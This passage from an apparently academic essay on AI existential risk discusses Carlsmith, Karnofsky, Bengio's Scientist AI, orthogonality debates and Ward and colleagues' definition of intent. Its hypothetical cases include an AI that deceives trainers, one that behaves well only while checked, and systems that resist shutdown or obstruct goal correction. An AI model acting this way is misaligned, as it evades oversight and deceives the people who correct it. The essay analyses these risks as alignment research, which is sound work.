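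A system can meet one condition without the others. AlphaGo plans but has no strategic awareness, and its skill at Go gives it no power. The language model in the paperclip story is extremely capable but does not plan. Carlsmith is concerned with systems that meet all three. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5%, a figure he called highly unstable, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

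He is also fairly modest about the conditions. He says there are other ways to worry about AI, including other routes to existential catastrophe, and he lists muddled ideas about agency among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead. He allows that someone might restate the argument in terms of how trained systems behave in new situations, without mentioning goals, but he thinks it is strongest when it assumes something like planning.

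### Why people could fix what does not resist

The most important step in Carlsmith's argument is a contrast between power-seeking AI and ordinary accidents. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it isn't trying to spread. Pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison because they copy themselves well, but they cannot out-think the people who fight them. An AI system that does not seek power can do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, and it will not try to keep that power when people move to stop it. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it became existential.

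Some arithmetic shows why resistance makes such a difference. Suppose a feed harms its users, and each monthly check has an independent one-in-ten chance of revealing the harm. The chance that at least one of twenty checks reveals it is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

Checking repeatedly makes up for weak tools. But a planner that knows when it is being checked can behave well until the check ends, so twenty checks may reveal no more than one.

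Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, offered the hopeful half of this reasoning in response to worries about AI in general. The science writer Shermer (2017) quotes him asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and suggesting that they would then turn the computers off. Carlsmith's argument supports Schmidt where the harm is passive, but it offers much less reassurance about a system that understands that people might notice and shut it down, and plans around both possibilities.

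Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, draws a similar contrast in his Cold Takes blog post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* He argues that a system is far more dangerous if it aims for the wrong states of the world than if it only does damage incidentally. He uses "aim" to mean choosing actions because they fit a plan for reaching a particular state, as Deep Blue did with checkmate. He imagines a user asking for a great TV at a great price from an assistant that can browse the web and spend the user's money. The assistant might haggle with a seller, but it might also lie to the seller or exploit a security flaw if either would get a better deal.

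The assistant in this example is trying to get a cheap TV, not to hurt the seller. The harm comes from the means it uses. Pursuing a goal is dangerous because it makes the system flexible. If the seller sees through one lie, the assistant has a reason to try another, whereas software that does damage by accident has no reason to look for another way to do it.

Karnofsky expects companies to notice deceptive emails about televisions and to train the behaviour away. He worries that training discourages only what the trainers catch. Suppose a trainer marks down a correct answer because it contradicts his mistaken belief about history. A system that follows the rule "say what the trainer will believe" then scores higher than one that follows "tell the truth". Over many rounds, correction can favour harm that people fail to see. Karnofsky assumes that developers take no specific measures against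 this, so he is describing a default rather than making a forecast.

This mechanism is a problem for the planner view, because selection of this kind does not require a self-model. When soot darkened the trees of industrial England, dark moths became common because birds ate more of the pale ones. The moths did not need to know their own colour for this to happen. Repeated testing of a feed could similarly leave only the harms that the tests miss. The arithmetic above would then fail even without a planner, because the checks would all miss the same harms.

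Supporters of the planner view can partly answer this by arguing that camouflage works only against the checks that selected for it, so a new kind of test should expose the harm. A strategically aware system, by contrast, could work out what the new test measures and adapt before anyone ran it. Even so, people can rely on detecting passive harm only if someone keeps looking for it in new ways.

### A design that leaves out the goals

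If the danger comes from planners, one remedy is to build capable systems that don't plan. Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system in 2025, which they call a Scientist AI. They name three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. They claim an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. They would remove goal-directedness and greatly restrict affordances.

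The diagnosis is close to Carlsmith's. Intelligence and goal-directedness roughly match his first two conditions, and the paper says that a system with all three pillars often becomes aware of its own situation. The two accounts differ somewhat on affordances. Carlsmith counts a system that can only answer questions as a possible planner, and he has a point, since it could choose an answer for its effect on the reader.

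The Scientist AI is meant to have no such choice. One part of it generates theories that might explain the available data $D$. Another part estimates the probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$ by averaging over the theories $T$:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T).$$

The weight $P(T \mid D)$ is larger for theories that fit the data well and smaller for theories that take longer to state. If two theories are equally credible, and one predicts that a drug will certainly kill the patient while the other predicts that it is safe, the system should report a 50% risk. Software could use such estimates to block another AI's actions when the risk was too high. Each question has a single correct probability given the data and the initial weights, so a perfectly trained system could not skew its answers to influence anyone. It would also keep no goals from one question to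 the next.

A real system would only approximate these probabilities, and its errors might reflect unwanted goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces this danger to "implicit agency", or goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified, and requires that training never reward a prediction for its consequences in the world. A dangerous predictor could then arise only by accident, and it would need to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions.

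The 2026 paper proves that this outcome is unlikely, but the proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and makes further assumptions about training. The researchers have specified the requirements for a procedure that would turn raw text into suitable data, but they have not yet built it. The Scientist AI is sensible to build if the planner view is right, but it offers little independent evidence for that view.

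A Scientist AI would not prevent every catastrophe either. The 2025 paper acknowledges that someone could turn it into an agent by asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. They could also use it to design a weapon. The 2026 paper's guarantees don't cover misuse or honest mistakes.

### Catastrophe without agency

Some critics of Carlsmith build on this gap, arguing that a highly capable AI could be catastrophic even if it never plans, because people can plan for it. Suppose an intelligence agency owns a system that excels at hacking and manipulation but has no goals. Its officers pick the targets, decide when to strike and when to lie low, and keep the system hidden. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is a small-scale example. It had no strategy, and its makers spent years planning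 the attack. If a small group used a far more capable tool to take permanent control, everyone else would be just as disempowered as under a rogue AI. The critics add that this could happen sooner, because the AI wouldn't need to be able to plan.

The officers and the system together meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions, but who does the planning still matters for prevention. Laws and access controls work on people in ways that they may not work on software. Human conspirators also have to communicate, which leaves traces, and they can direct only a limited number of systems at once.

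Misuse does not refute Carlsmith's argument, because he assessed one route to catastrophe and said there were others. He also counts organisations made up mainly of people, such as companies and states, as human, though he adds that they may still be harmful. The misuse scenario does refute a stronger claim that people might draw from his report, that an AI without a self-model could never play a central part in a permanent loss of agency. But it gives little support to the view that optimisation alone is enough, because the scenario still includes a human planner who knows their own situation and resists correction.

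Failing institutions are a more serious problem for the view. Carlsmith is optimistic about passive harm because he thinks people would notice it and respond. In the *Policy myopia* scenario, delegation damages the abilities they would need for this, though no one plans the damage or defends it against correction.

Bengio and colleagues observe that human activity is causing a mass extinction of other species without anyone intending it. Humans are planners, but they did not need to outwit the species they wiped out, because most of those species had no way to stop them. Resistance to correction makes harm last when the victims could otherwise stop it, but if they have already lost the means to do so, the harm can last without any resistance. Carlsmith's argument gives a reason to doubt that people could lose those means through delegation alone, but it does not rule this out.

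### What the moderate view predicts

If Carlsmith is right about resistance, people should be able to detect harm from systems without a self-model through patient measurement, and stop it by changing the objective or turning the system off. Knight Capital's faulty software, for example, had no plan to keep trading against the firm's wishes, although stopping it did not recover the money. Similarly, if a feed narrows its users' lives, its effects should change when engineers change what it optimises.

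The prediction applies only to the machine, not to its owners, who may have their own reasons to keep it running. It would be wrong if such harm continued after people had identified it and seriously tried to end it, with no human planner obstructing them. It would also be wrong if the harm stayed hidden until the people affected could no longer repair it.

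## The view that a capable system would reflect and stop, and the reply that the damage could come first

Carlsmith relies on people to notice and end harm from a system that doesn't resist. Some philosophers and scientists instead rely on the system itself. They think that a system clever enough to take lasting control of people's lives would also be clever enough to ask whether its goal was worth pursuing, and would stop once it saw that it wasn't. If they are right, the worst harm would have to come from moderately capable systems, which would be too limited to reflect and perhaps too limited to do much damage.

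### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The most careful argument of this kind comes from the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reduce the usual case for an AI catastrophe to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and final goals as independent. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them, which would make the argument invalid. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching whatever goal one has.

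Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, we would expect a mind that far exceeds ours to be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, since humans can do this, sometimes on ethical grounds. If both are about instrumental intelligence, game-playing programs already have a superhuman amount of it, and they pose no threat because they have no information about anything beyond the board. To make such a program dangerous, writers like Omohundro imagine that it starts to think about its electricity supply and the psychology of its opponents. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could think about those things would not also think about its own goal.

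Müller and Cannon illustrate the puzzle with an imaginary descendant of AlphaGo. In the usual story, the system can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it never concludes that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts them. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that the system would have the first two thoughts but not the others.

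They also compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to the general of an army, who must keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes. The general might decide to lose a battle to win the war. This comparison seems to help their opponents, because in the example she never questions the war itself. A machine with her talents might rethink its whole approach to winning at Go without asking whether winning matters.

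Müller and Cannon don't claim enough to support the hopeful view that a capable system would reflect and stop. They accept that a merely instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. They also allow that there may be a continuum between the two kinds of intelligence, and that designers might find a technical "middle way" along it.

### Deutsch on goals as ideas

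In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), David Deutsch, a physicist who pioneered the theory of quantum computing, takes his account of thinking from the philosopher Karl Popper. On this account, people learn by guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses, most of which are wrong. In an interview on Conversations with Tyler, he described human thought as error correction. He expects any artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think as flexibly as a person, to work in fundamentally the same way.

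Deutsch counts goals among the ideas open to criticism. A chess program gets better when its designers increasingly confine its search to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could choose not to, decide halfway through that an interesting game was better than a win, or invent a different game. Deutsch concludes that nobody can build an AGI by fixing an objective and training a program to meet it. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a talk recorded with Clifford Siskin, he called AI, considered as a computer program, the opposite of AGI.

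He adds that a mind forced into a single obsession gets worse at dealing with unforeseen difficulties. His evidence is human prehistory, when, he argues, people had creative minds for hundreds of thousands of years, but their cultures suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that almost nothing improved. A paperclip-obsessed AGI should have the same handicap.

Deutsch says that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and that the way to live with them is to give them full rights and membership of an open society. So his theory supports the claim that an AGI could change its mind, but not the claim that it would stop. It also gives no reason to expect safety from the kind of AI that he says cannot question its objective. In Naval's *Deutsch Files III*, he remarks that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it, and this limit applies to his own predictions too.

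### What a system would judge its goals by

A system that can question its goals still needs a standard by which to judge them. The mathematician Olle Häggström made this point central to his reply to Müller and Cannon, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). In his example, a paperclip maximiser might well wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. But it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each led to, so its reflection would usually end in goal preservation.

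Häggström also answers the charge of arbitrariness. He distinguishes being able to consider a proposition from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would stop it from believing so. Similarly, if "utility" means games of Go won, the proposition that killing all humans has negative utility is false, and a very clever Go machine would reject it. This argument depends on letting the machine's own goal define "utility".

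Eli Tyre, in *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, makes a similar reply to followers of Deutsch and Popper, who call themselves critical rationalists. He agrees that an AGI's goals would be ideas and expects them to change over time, perhaps more readily than a person's, since a machine could edit its own code. But he thinks people always criticise one goal by the standard of another. A student deciding whether to become a doctor might think about money, happiness, saving lives or pleasing his parents. Nobody could talk him out of medicine by pointing out that a career spent painting things orange would make the world more orange, because he doesn't care how orange the world is.

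Criticism of this kind can go on for a long time without changing a goal. Tyre reports that in his workshops, people with little interest in sex generally do not want more interest in it, and people with a strong interest would hate to lose it, though both groups are free to think it over. He believes that human moral reflection draws on feelings such as empathy, guilt and a sense of fairness, which evolution happened to give us, and that a machine starting from other feelings, or none, could reach very different conclusions.

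Tyre's argument is strongest for a machine with one goal, or with goals that overlap very little with ours. It is weaker for a system with many half-formed and conflicting aims, some picked up from human writing. Such a system might care enough about fairness for an argument from fairness to persuade it. Whether it did would depend on how people trained it, and not on its intelligence alone.

### Whether reason finds moral truth

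A system could escape this circle if some things are right or wrong whatever anyone wants, because it could then judge its goal by that standard instead of by its other goals. Moral realists believe such a standard exists, and some of them expect a superior mind to discover more about ethics, much as it would about physics.

Häggström points out that this hope requires more than moral realism. Any sufficiently intelligent agent must also be able to learn the moral truths, and learning them must be enough to make it act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The requirement about motivation is related to moral internalism, which in a strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motive to do it. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism and 41%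 towards internalism, but these figures don't show how many held both views. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, thinks it clear that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

The philosopher Dung argues that even strong internalism gives no protection, because it is a view about what counts as a moral judgement and does not predict how knowledge will affect a mind. Strong internalists accept that a professor could write excellent papers on ethics and feel no motivation at all to do what they recommend. They only deny that she sincerely judges anything to be right. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, they would conclude that it had not made a genuine moral judgement.

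In a more practical version of the hope, which Dung also discusses, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If so, it would be hard to remove a system's moral sense without damaging its general ability. Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A superintelligence might give the best available answer to any ethical question and have no wish to act on it.

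Dung also gives positive evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise reward. Developers can train a system to earn almost any reward very well, including foolish ones. Some video-game systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned points. Dung admits that games may be a poor guide here. It is an open question whether developers could also use almost any reward to train a system that is capable across a wide range of real-world tasks. If they could not, Railton might be partly right.

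These arguments make it hard to maintain that a superintelligence could not have bad goals. Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that anyone who holds this view must accept that there is some goal no highly capable system could pursue, even if a whole human society spent a million years trying to build one that did, which is very hard to believe. But *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises writers on AI risk for tending to slide from the claim that such systems are possible to the claim that they are likely, and that criticism applies here. Dung himself describes most of his argument as negative, and says it leaves open how hard it would be to deliberately give an advanced system decent goals.

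An experiment might tell us more about how likely a capable system is to reflect and stop. *A testable approach to AI value alignment* proposes checking whether more intelligent systems converge on ethical conclusions when they reason about terms like human welfare, even if their training data contained no moral information. Convergence would be evidence for Railton's view, but it wouldn't answer Dung's question about motivation, since a system can reach a conclusion in an essay and ignore it elsewhere.

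When a biologist asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow goal, he answered that a machine which did so would never have had that goal. He now concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, and if the Tall Order is true, a very intelligent agent can't have them. He remains sceptical of the Tall Order, but he gives it some probability and lowers his estimate of the danger accordingly.

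Even a system that found the moral truth and acted on it might not leave people in charge of their lives. Bostrom considered the possibility that the morally right thing to do is to maximise pleasure. In that case a superintelligence would have reason to convert all available matter, including us, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. People could also lose their agency if the moral truth were less extreme, for example if their comfort mattered more than their freedom to choose.

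Häggström, taking up a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal as moving through a space of possible goals until it settles. If the orthogonality thesis is true, it could settle almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, it can settle at only one point. The number of points where it could settle might also lie between these extremes. None of these possibilities determines how long settling would take, so a system certain to reach the right goal eventually could still take twenty years to do so.

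### The damage could come first

The critical rationalists whom Tyre answers come close to admitting that the damage could come first. In his summary of their position, which he says they accepted as good, an AI might get "hung up" on some set of ideas, as neurotic people do, and a very powerful one could do a lot of damage before it got unstuck. They regard this as a real risk, though far from enough to make doom the default outcome.

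One can use the admission to argue against the hopeful view. The reconstruction below combines premises that different writers hold for different purposes.

1. A system can have the power to change the world without the power to question its goals.
2. The power to change the world can arrive earlier.
3. Some changes to the world cannot be undone.
4. So a loss of human agency can become permanent before the system begins to reflect.

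Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage, which supports the opening premise. Dung thinks it plausible that an AI could overpower humanity by being better than people in a few strategically important areas, without being a superintelligence. Tyre also sees a danger in handing more and more of society's key functions to powerful systems that are not general.

Deutsch offers the best support for the premise about order, although he doesn't draw this conclusion. He holds that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that AGI is very hard to build and shows no sign of being imminent. If he is right, today's kind of AI could go on getting more powerful for decades without getting any closer to questioning its objective. Anyone who separates the two kinds of machine this firmly should therefore expect a longer period in which the damage could happen.

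Nobody has reversed the change that early bacteria made by releasing oxygen, or the extinction of a species. Mitelut and colleagues argue that human agency is not self-preserving, and that people could lose it even if no AI sought power.

The conclusion is only that the loss can happen, and even that requires a further assumption that the irreversible change would come after the system becomes powerful and before it reflects. Whether it would depends on how quickly the system causes the change and how soon it reflects.

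### How the timing works

Some invented figures show what the answer depends on. Suppose a system controls 1% of the decisions in some domain, such as lending or hiring, and its share doubles every six months. Suppose also that people cannot recover control once the share passes 50%. After $t$ months the share is

$$s(t) = 1\% \times 2^{t/6},$$

and it reaches 50% when

$$t = 6 \log_2 50 \approx 34 \text{ months}.$$

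| When the system reflects | Its share of decisions | Time left before the line |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 16% | about 10 months |
| 30 months | 32% | about 4 months |
| 48 months | over 50% | none |

Reflection can help at two years, but at four years it is too late. (The formula gives 256% at four years, so growth must have slowed by then, but only after the system had crossed the line.) Starting to reflect in month 33 is also too late, because halting the growth takes time. If it took six months, the system would have to start by about month 28.

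The result changes little with the exact shape of the curve. Suppose growth slows as the share rises, so that the ratio of the system's decisions to everyone else's doubles every six months. The system then reaches 50% at about 40 months instead of 34, and reflection at four years is still too late. Halving the starting share delays the 50% point by only six months. The doubling time matters much more. If the share doubled once a year, the system would take about 68 months to reach 50%. At four years its share would be 16%, so reflection would come about 20 months before that point. Nobody knows the real values, so the example cannot show that reflection would come too late.

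The 50% line also leaves unclear whether the loss of control is permanent. At that point people cannot take control back with the means left to them, but a system that reconsidered its goal in the fourth year might return it. Depending on the system until then would already be a harm, and people who had forgotten how to make a decision would gain little from getting it back. But the loss would outlast the system's reconsideration only if the system had destroyed something that it could not restore either.

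### Reflection that comes in time but points the wrong way

The table is based on the assumption that a system that reflects will want to stop. Häggström's paperclip maximiser shows why it might not. A system that examined its goal after two years, when it was making 16% of the decisions, might conclude that the goal was fine and that its main problem was the people who could still change that goal. Early reflection would then be worse than none, because a system that had never considered the matter would have no reason to obstruct them.

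The hopeful view therefore requires that reflection come early enough and that it lead the system in a good direction, and either condition could fail without the other. Someone could accept everything Deutsch says about minds correcting their own errors and still expect the correction to come too late. Someone else could be sure that reflection would come early and fear it for that reason, because they expect it to lead in a bad direction.

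Häggström describes a case in which a paperclip maximiser gives up its goal. A more powerful AI captures it and offers a bargain. If the maximiser agrees to care about ecosystems instead, its captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. The maximiser agrees because this leads to more paperclips. People might hope to strike similar bargains with a system that controlled 16% of the decisions, but they would need to be strong enough to carry out the threat, which gets harder as the system's share grows.

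### If competence and reflection grow together

Müller and Cannon's argument suggests a way to challenge the premise that damage could come before reflection. To escape from the chessboard, a machine has to consider the situation beyond its task. If that ability also lets it question its goals, it cannot become dangerous before it can reflect. Suppose, in the invented example, that a system begins to reflect once it is competent enough to run 20% of the decisions. If its competence sets its share, it begins to reflect after about 26 months. With faster growth, it would reach both this point and the 50% line sooner, but reflection would still come first.

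The objection that a capable system would reflect and stop is a good one where a system gains control through its own broad understanding, but it applies less well where people hand control over. A lender might install the same scoring program in every branch, and the program would then make a larger share of decisions without becoming any more competent. Its power would come from people's trust in it, or from the money it saved them, and neither requires the program to understand anything beyond credit.

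Deutsch's history also counts against the objection. On his account, prehistoric people were capable of open-ended criticism but hardly used it for hundreds of thousands of years. During that time, their crude and error-filled knowledge still let them outclass every other large animal. So creatures may be able to reflect long before they make much use of that ability, and they can dominate others while seldom questioning their aims. Obsession may weaken a mind, as he claims, but that weakness did little to protect the other animals.

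Whether a generally capable system would also question its goals remains an empirical question. Humans are the only clear example of general intelligence, and they have both the ability to pursue goals and the ability to question them, even if they don't always use both. Theorems link broad competence to having a model of the world, but a system can have an excellent model of the world without ever questioning what it uses the model for.

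### If people do the reflecting instead

A simpler reply to the damage-first argument is that people can reflect for the system, so its own failure to reflect need not matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a remedy of this kind, in which people keep updating the objective. In the invented example, someone who checked at two years would find the system making 16% of decisions and could refuse to let it make more. The loss would become permanent only if people also failed to reflect in time.

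They might fail through inattention, because doubling looks harmless for most of its course. At 17 months, halfway to the line, the system would have only about 7% of the decisions, and six months before the line it would have 25%. A regulator who began to worry at 25% and took a year to act would be too late. But this is a reason to look early and to measure growth as well as size, which people know how to do.

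Mitelut and colleagues argue that human goals and values form in a social and biological setting, and that a system that changes this setting may change the goals people use to judge it. If a feed has made its users easier to please, they may look at what it does and approve. Their reflection would then come in time but still go wrong, much as a machine's might. Experiments and records of real systems can help to settle how often this happens.

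People also need to be able to act on what they find, and whether they can depends partly on what else the unreflective system lacks. A feed with no model of its own off switch will not interfere when people try to turn it off. The coffee-fetching robot in Ward and colleagues' example could interfere, because it can plan around its switch. The damage-first argument is most worrying for systems like the robot, which can resist correction but have not begun to question their goals.

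## How to tell an intended outcome from a side effect

The coffee-fetching robot plans to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, but people disagree about whether it intends to. Some would say it does because resistance is part of its plan, while others would say a machine without feelings cannot intend anything. Computer scientists have tried for decades to define intention precisely enough to settle such cases, but they still have not agreed on a definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reviews their attempts and reports that one influential textbook calls the search for a formal definition "the road to hell".

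Ward and colleagues define intent by comparing what an agent did with what it could have done instead, without referring to the agent's feelings.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

On one definition, an agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. For example, Bob burned down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroyed Alice's car. Leaving the garage alone would have been just as good for Bob if the insurer had been certain to pay anyway, so he intended to get the money. It would have been no better for him if Alice's car had been certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

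The test also covers the steps an agent takes towards its goal. The coffee robot wouldn't need to get beans if there were already some in the kitchen, and it wouldn't need to resist shutdown if nobody could switch it off before the coffee arrived. So it intends both to get the beans and to stay on, though it values neither for its own sake.

Another example shows why the test has to look at particular outcomes. A robot surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it, and the patient dies. The operation caused the death, but the robot did not intend it. Although the patient would also have died without surgery, operating was the better choice because it offered the only chance of survival.

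Lawyers call this kind of intention direct. They also recognise indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. A man who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the people on board, even if he would be glad if they survived. By that standard, Bob probably also intended to destroy the car. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent, so a court might still treat a harm that counts as a side effect under their test as intentional.

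### The formal version

The formal definition uses a causal model, a diagram of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. One variable is the agent's decision, others are its possible results, and at least one measures utility, meaning how well things go by the agent's own standard. Outside factors, such as a user's mood, introduce chance, and each full combination of their values is called a setting. The model represents the world as the agent believes it to be.

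Let $\pi$ be the policy that the agent followed, $\hat\pi$ an alternative, and $Y$ a set of outcomes. The central condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\!\left[U_{Y_{\pi\mid W}}\right].$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy, $\pi$. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if, in each setting listed in $W$, the outcomes in $Y$ were the same as under $\pi$. When the inequality holds, guaranteeing those outcomes removes the agent's reason to prefer $\pi$ to the alternative.

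This condition alone counts too many outcomes as intended. Guaranteeing Bob both the money and the destruction of the car would also remove his reason to light the fire, so the car's destruction would count as intended. The definition therefore adds a minimality condition, which requires that removing anything from $Y$ or $W$ makes the inequality fail. Guaranteeing the money alone is enough to remove Bob's reason, so the minimality condition excludes the car's destruction.

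A test for intention sometimes has to consider several outcomes together. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), whose definition Ward and colleagues build on, illustrate this in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and each death is worth 50 units to him. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. He would have no reason to plant it only if both deaths were guaranteed. A test that considered each death separately would therefore conclude, absurdly, that he intended neither.

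Requiring $W$ to be minimal excludes outcomes that are due to luck. If a user sometimes falls asleep with the app open, the feed gets credit for the viewing. The feed did nothing to cause this, so those settings drop out of $W$ and the viewing does not count as intended. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that an agent cannot intend an outcome that it believes it cannot influence. They criticise Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's older definition on this point because it requires an intended outcome to be the best one possible. If a sleeping user is the best result for the feed, that definition would count the feed as intending only that viewing.

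Both definitions compare the agent's choice with a list of alternatives that somebody has to draw up, and changing the list can change which outcomes count as intended. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays \$1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. A second job would have paid the same and pleased his parents instead. If the alternative is not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If the alternative is the second job, he intended only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

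### A feed and its user's habit

To apply the test to a feed, suppose addictive content brings in 1 viewing session a day from a user and helpful content brings in 0.8. The addictive content also has the lasting effects of getting her into the habit of opening the app and leading her to give up reading. The feed is optimised only for the number of sessions.

| What is certain to happen either way | Sessions from addictive content | Sessions from helpful content |
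|---|---|---|
| Neither effect | 1 | 0.8 |
| She forms the habit | 1 | 1 |
| She gives up reading | 1 | 0.8 |
| Both effects | 1 | 1 |

If she were going to form the habit anyway, helpful content would do just as well, so the feed intended the habit. If she were going to give up reading anyway, helpful content would still bring in only 0.8, so the loss of reading was a side effect. The last row does not change this, because the habit alone is enough to make helpful content do just as well.

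The test depends on the gap between 1 and 0.8. In Ward and colleagues' own toy feed, both kinds of content score 1, so helpful content is just as good even without a guaranteed outcome, and the test can't identify a reason for choosing one over the other.

Small changes to the case can turn the end of her reading from a side effect into an intended outcome. Suppose the hours she used to spend on books now go to the app, so that a guaranteed end to her reading would also lift helpful content to 1. The feed would then have intended that loss too. Or suppose either effect alone lifted helpful content to 0.9 and the two together lifted it to 1. The feed would then have intended both, as Louis intended both deaths. She stops reading books and loses just as much in every version.

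The result also depends on the list of alternatives. If the feed's only other option were to show her nothing, a guaranteed habit would lead her to an empty screen and bring in no sessions, so the habit would not count as intended under the test. If the company could have shown her helpful content, that is the fairer comparison, but anyone who claims that a feed intended to hook its users should say what the feed could have done instead.

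### Reading intentions off behaviour

Nobody can easily inspect the beliefs of a trained system, if it has any. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version of the definition that depends only on behaviour. An observer guarantees an outcome in the system's real surroundings and watches whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and guaranteeing anything less would not have changed the policy, the system intended the outcome. The observer does not need to know the system's goal.

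The two versions agree if the system meets two conditions. It must be "robustly optimal", which means that it finds the best policy however its surroundings change, and it must stick with a policy only when that policy does strictly better than the alternative. The feed shows why the second condition is necessary. Once the habit is certain, both kinds of content score 1, so an optimal feed might keep showing addictive content. An observer would see no change and wrongly conclude that the feed had never intended the habit.

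The first condition is much harder for real systems to meet. A feed whose rule is fixed after training might behave the same way even if someone guaranteed the outcome. To test it fairly, the observer would have to guarantee the outcome and then retrain the feed.

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version on two kinds of system. The first was an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Other researchers had trained an agent on this game and then placed the coin directly in front of it, and the agent still ran to the end of the level. Being guaranteed the coin did not change its behaviour, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in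 front of it, so by the same test it had intended to get the coin. Checking every combination of outcomes was impractical, and the first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. The result is still useful, because an observer watching the first agent in the standard game would have thought it was trying to get the coin.

The second system was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the message also said that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised him to chew the aspirin unless he was allergic. On the behavioural definition, this change in advice implies that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help. In another test, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana", and it gave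 hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but not when the user mentioned an apple. When the instructions said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make the explosive, since it refused to translate the instructions when he already had that knowledge.

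Ward and colleagues offer two explanations and do not choose between them. The first is that GPT-4 may not have recognised the French text as a recipe for explosives until the user named them. It would then resemble the man in an old philosophical example who is driving to kill his uncle. Nerves make him drive badly, and he runs over a pedestrian who happens to be the uncle. He did not intend that death, because he did not know whom he was hitting. The second explanation is that GPT-4 may have understood the text from the start, and the word "C-4" may have changed its trade-off between being helpful and being harmless. In that case, it may have intended to inform the user after all.

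The same difficulty probably arises in other cases too. Experimenters can move a coin without telling the agent anything, but here they guaranteed an outcome by adding a sentence to a language model's prompt, and that sentence can change the answer for other reasons. The news about the ambulance could also have done this. Because only one exchange is shown for each condition, these tests are best read as illustrations of a method.

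Later work has used the definition more often than it has tested it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses it to distinguish deception from accidental misleading. The paper applies the definition to a system's design, so an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. A system's design is easier to check than a model's beliefs, but it is evidence of the designers' intentions rather than the model's.

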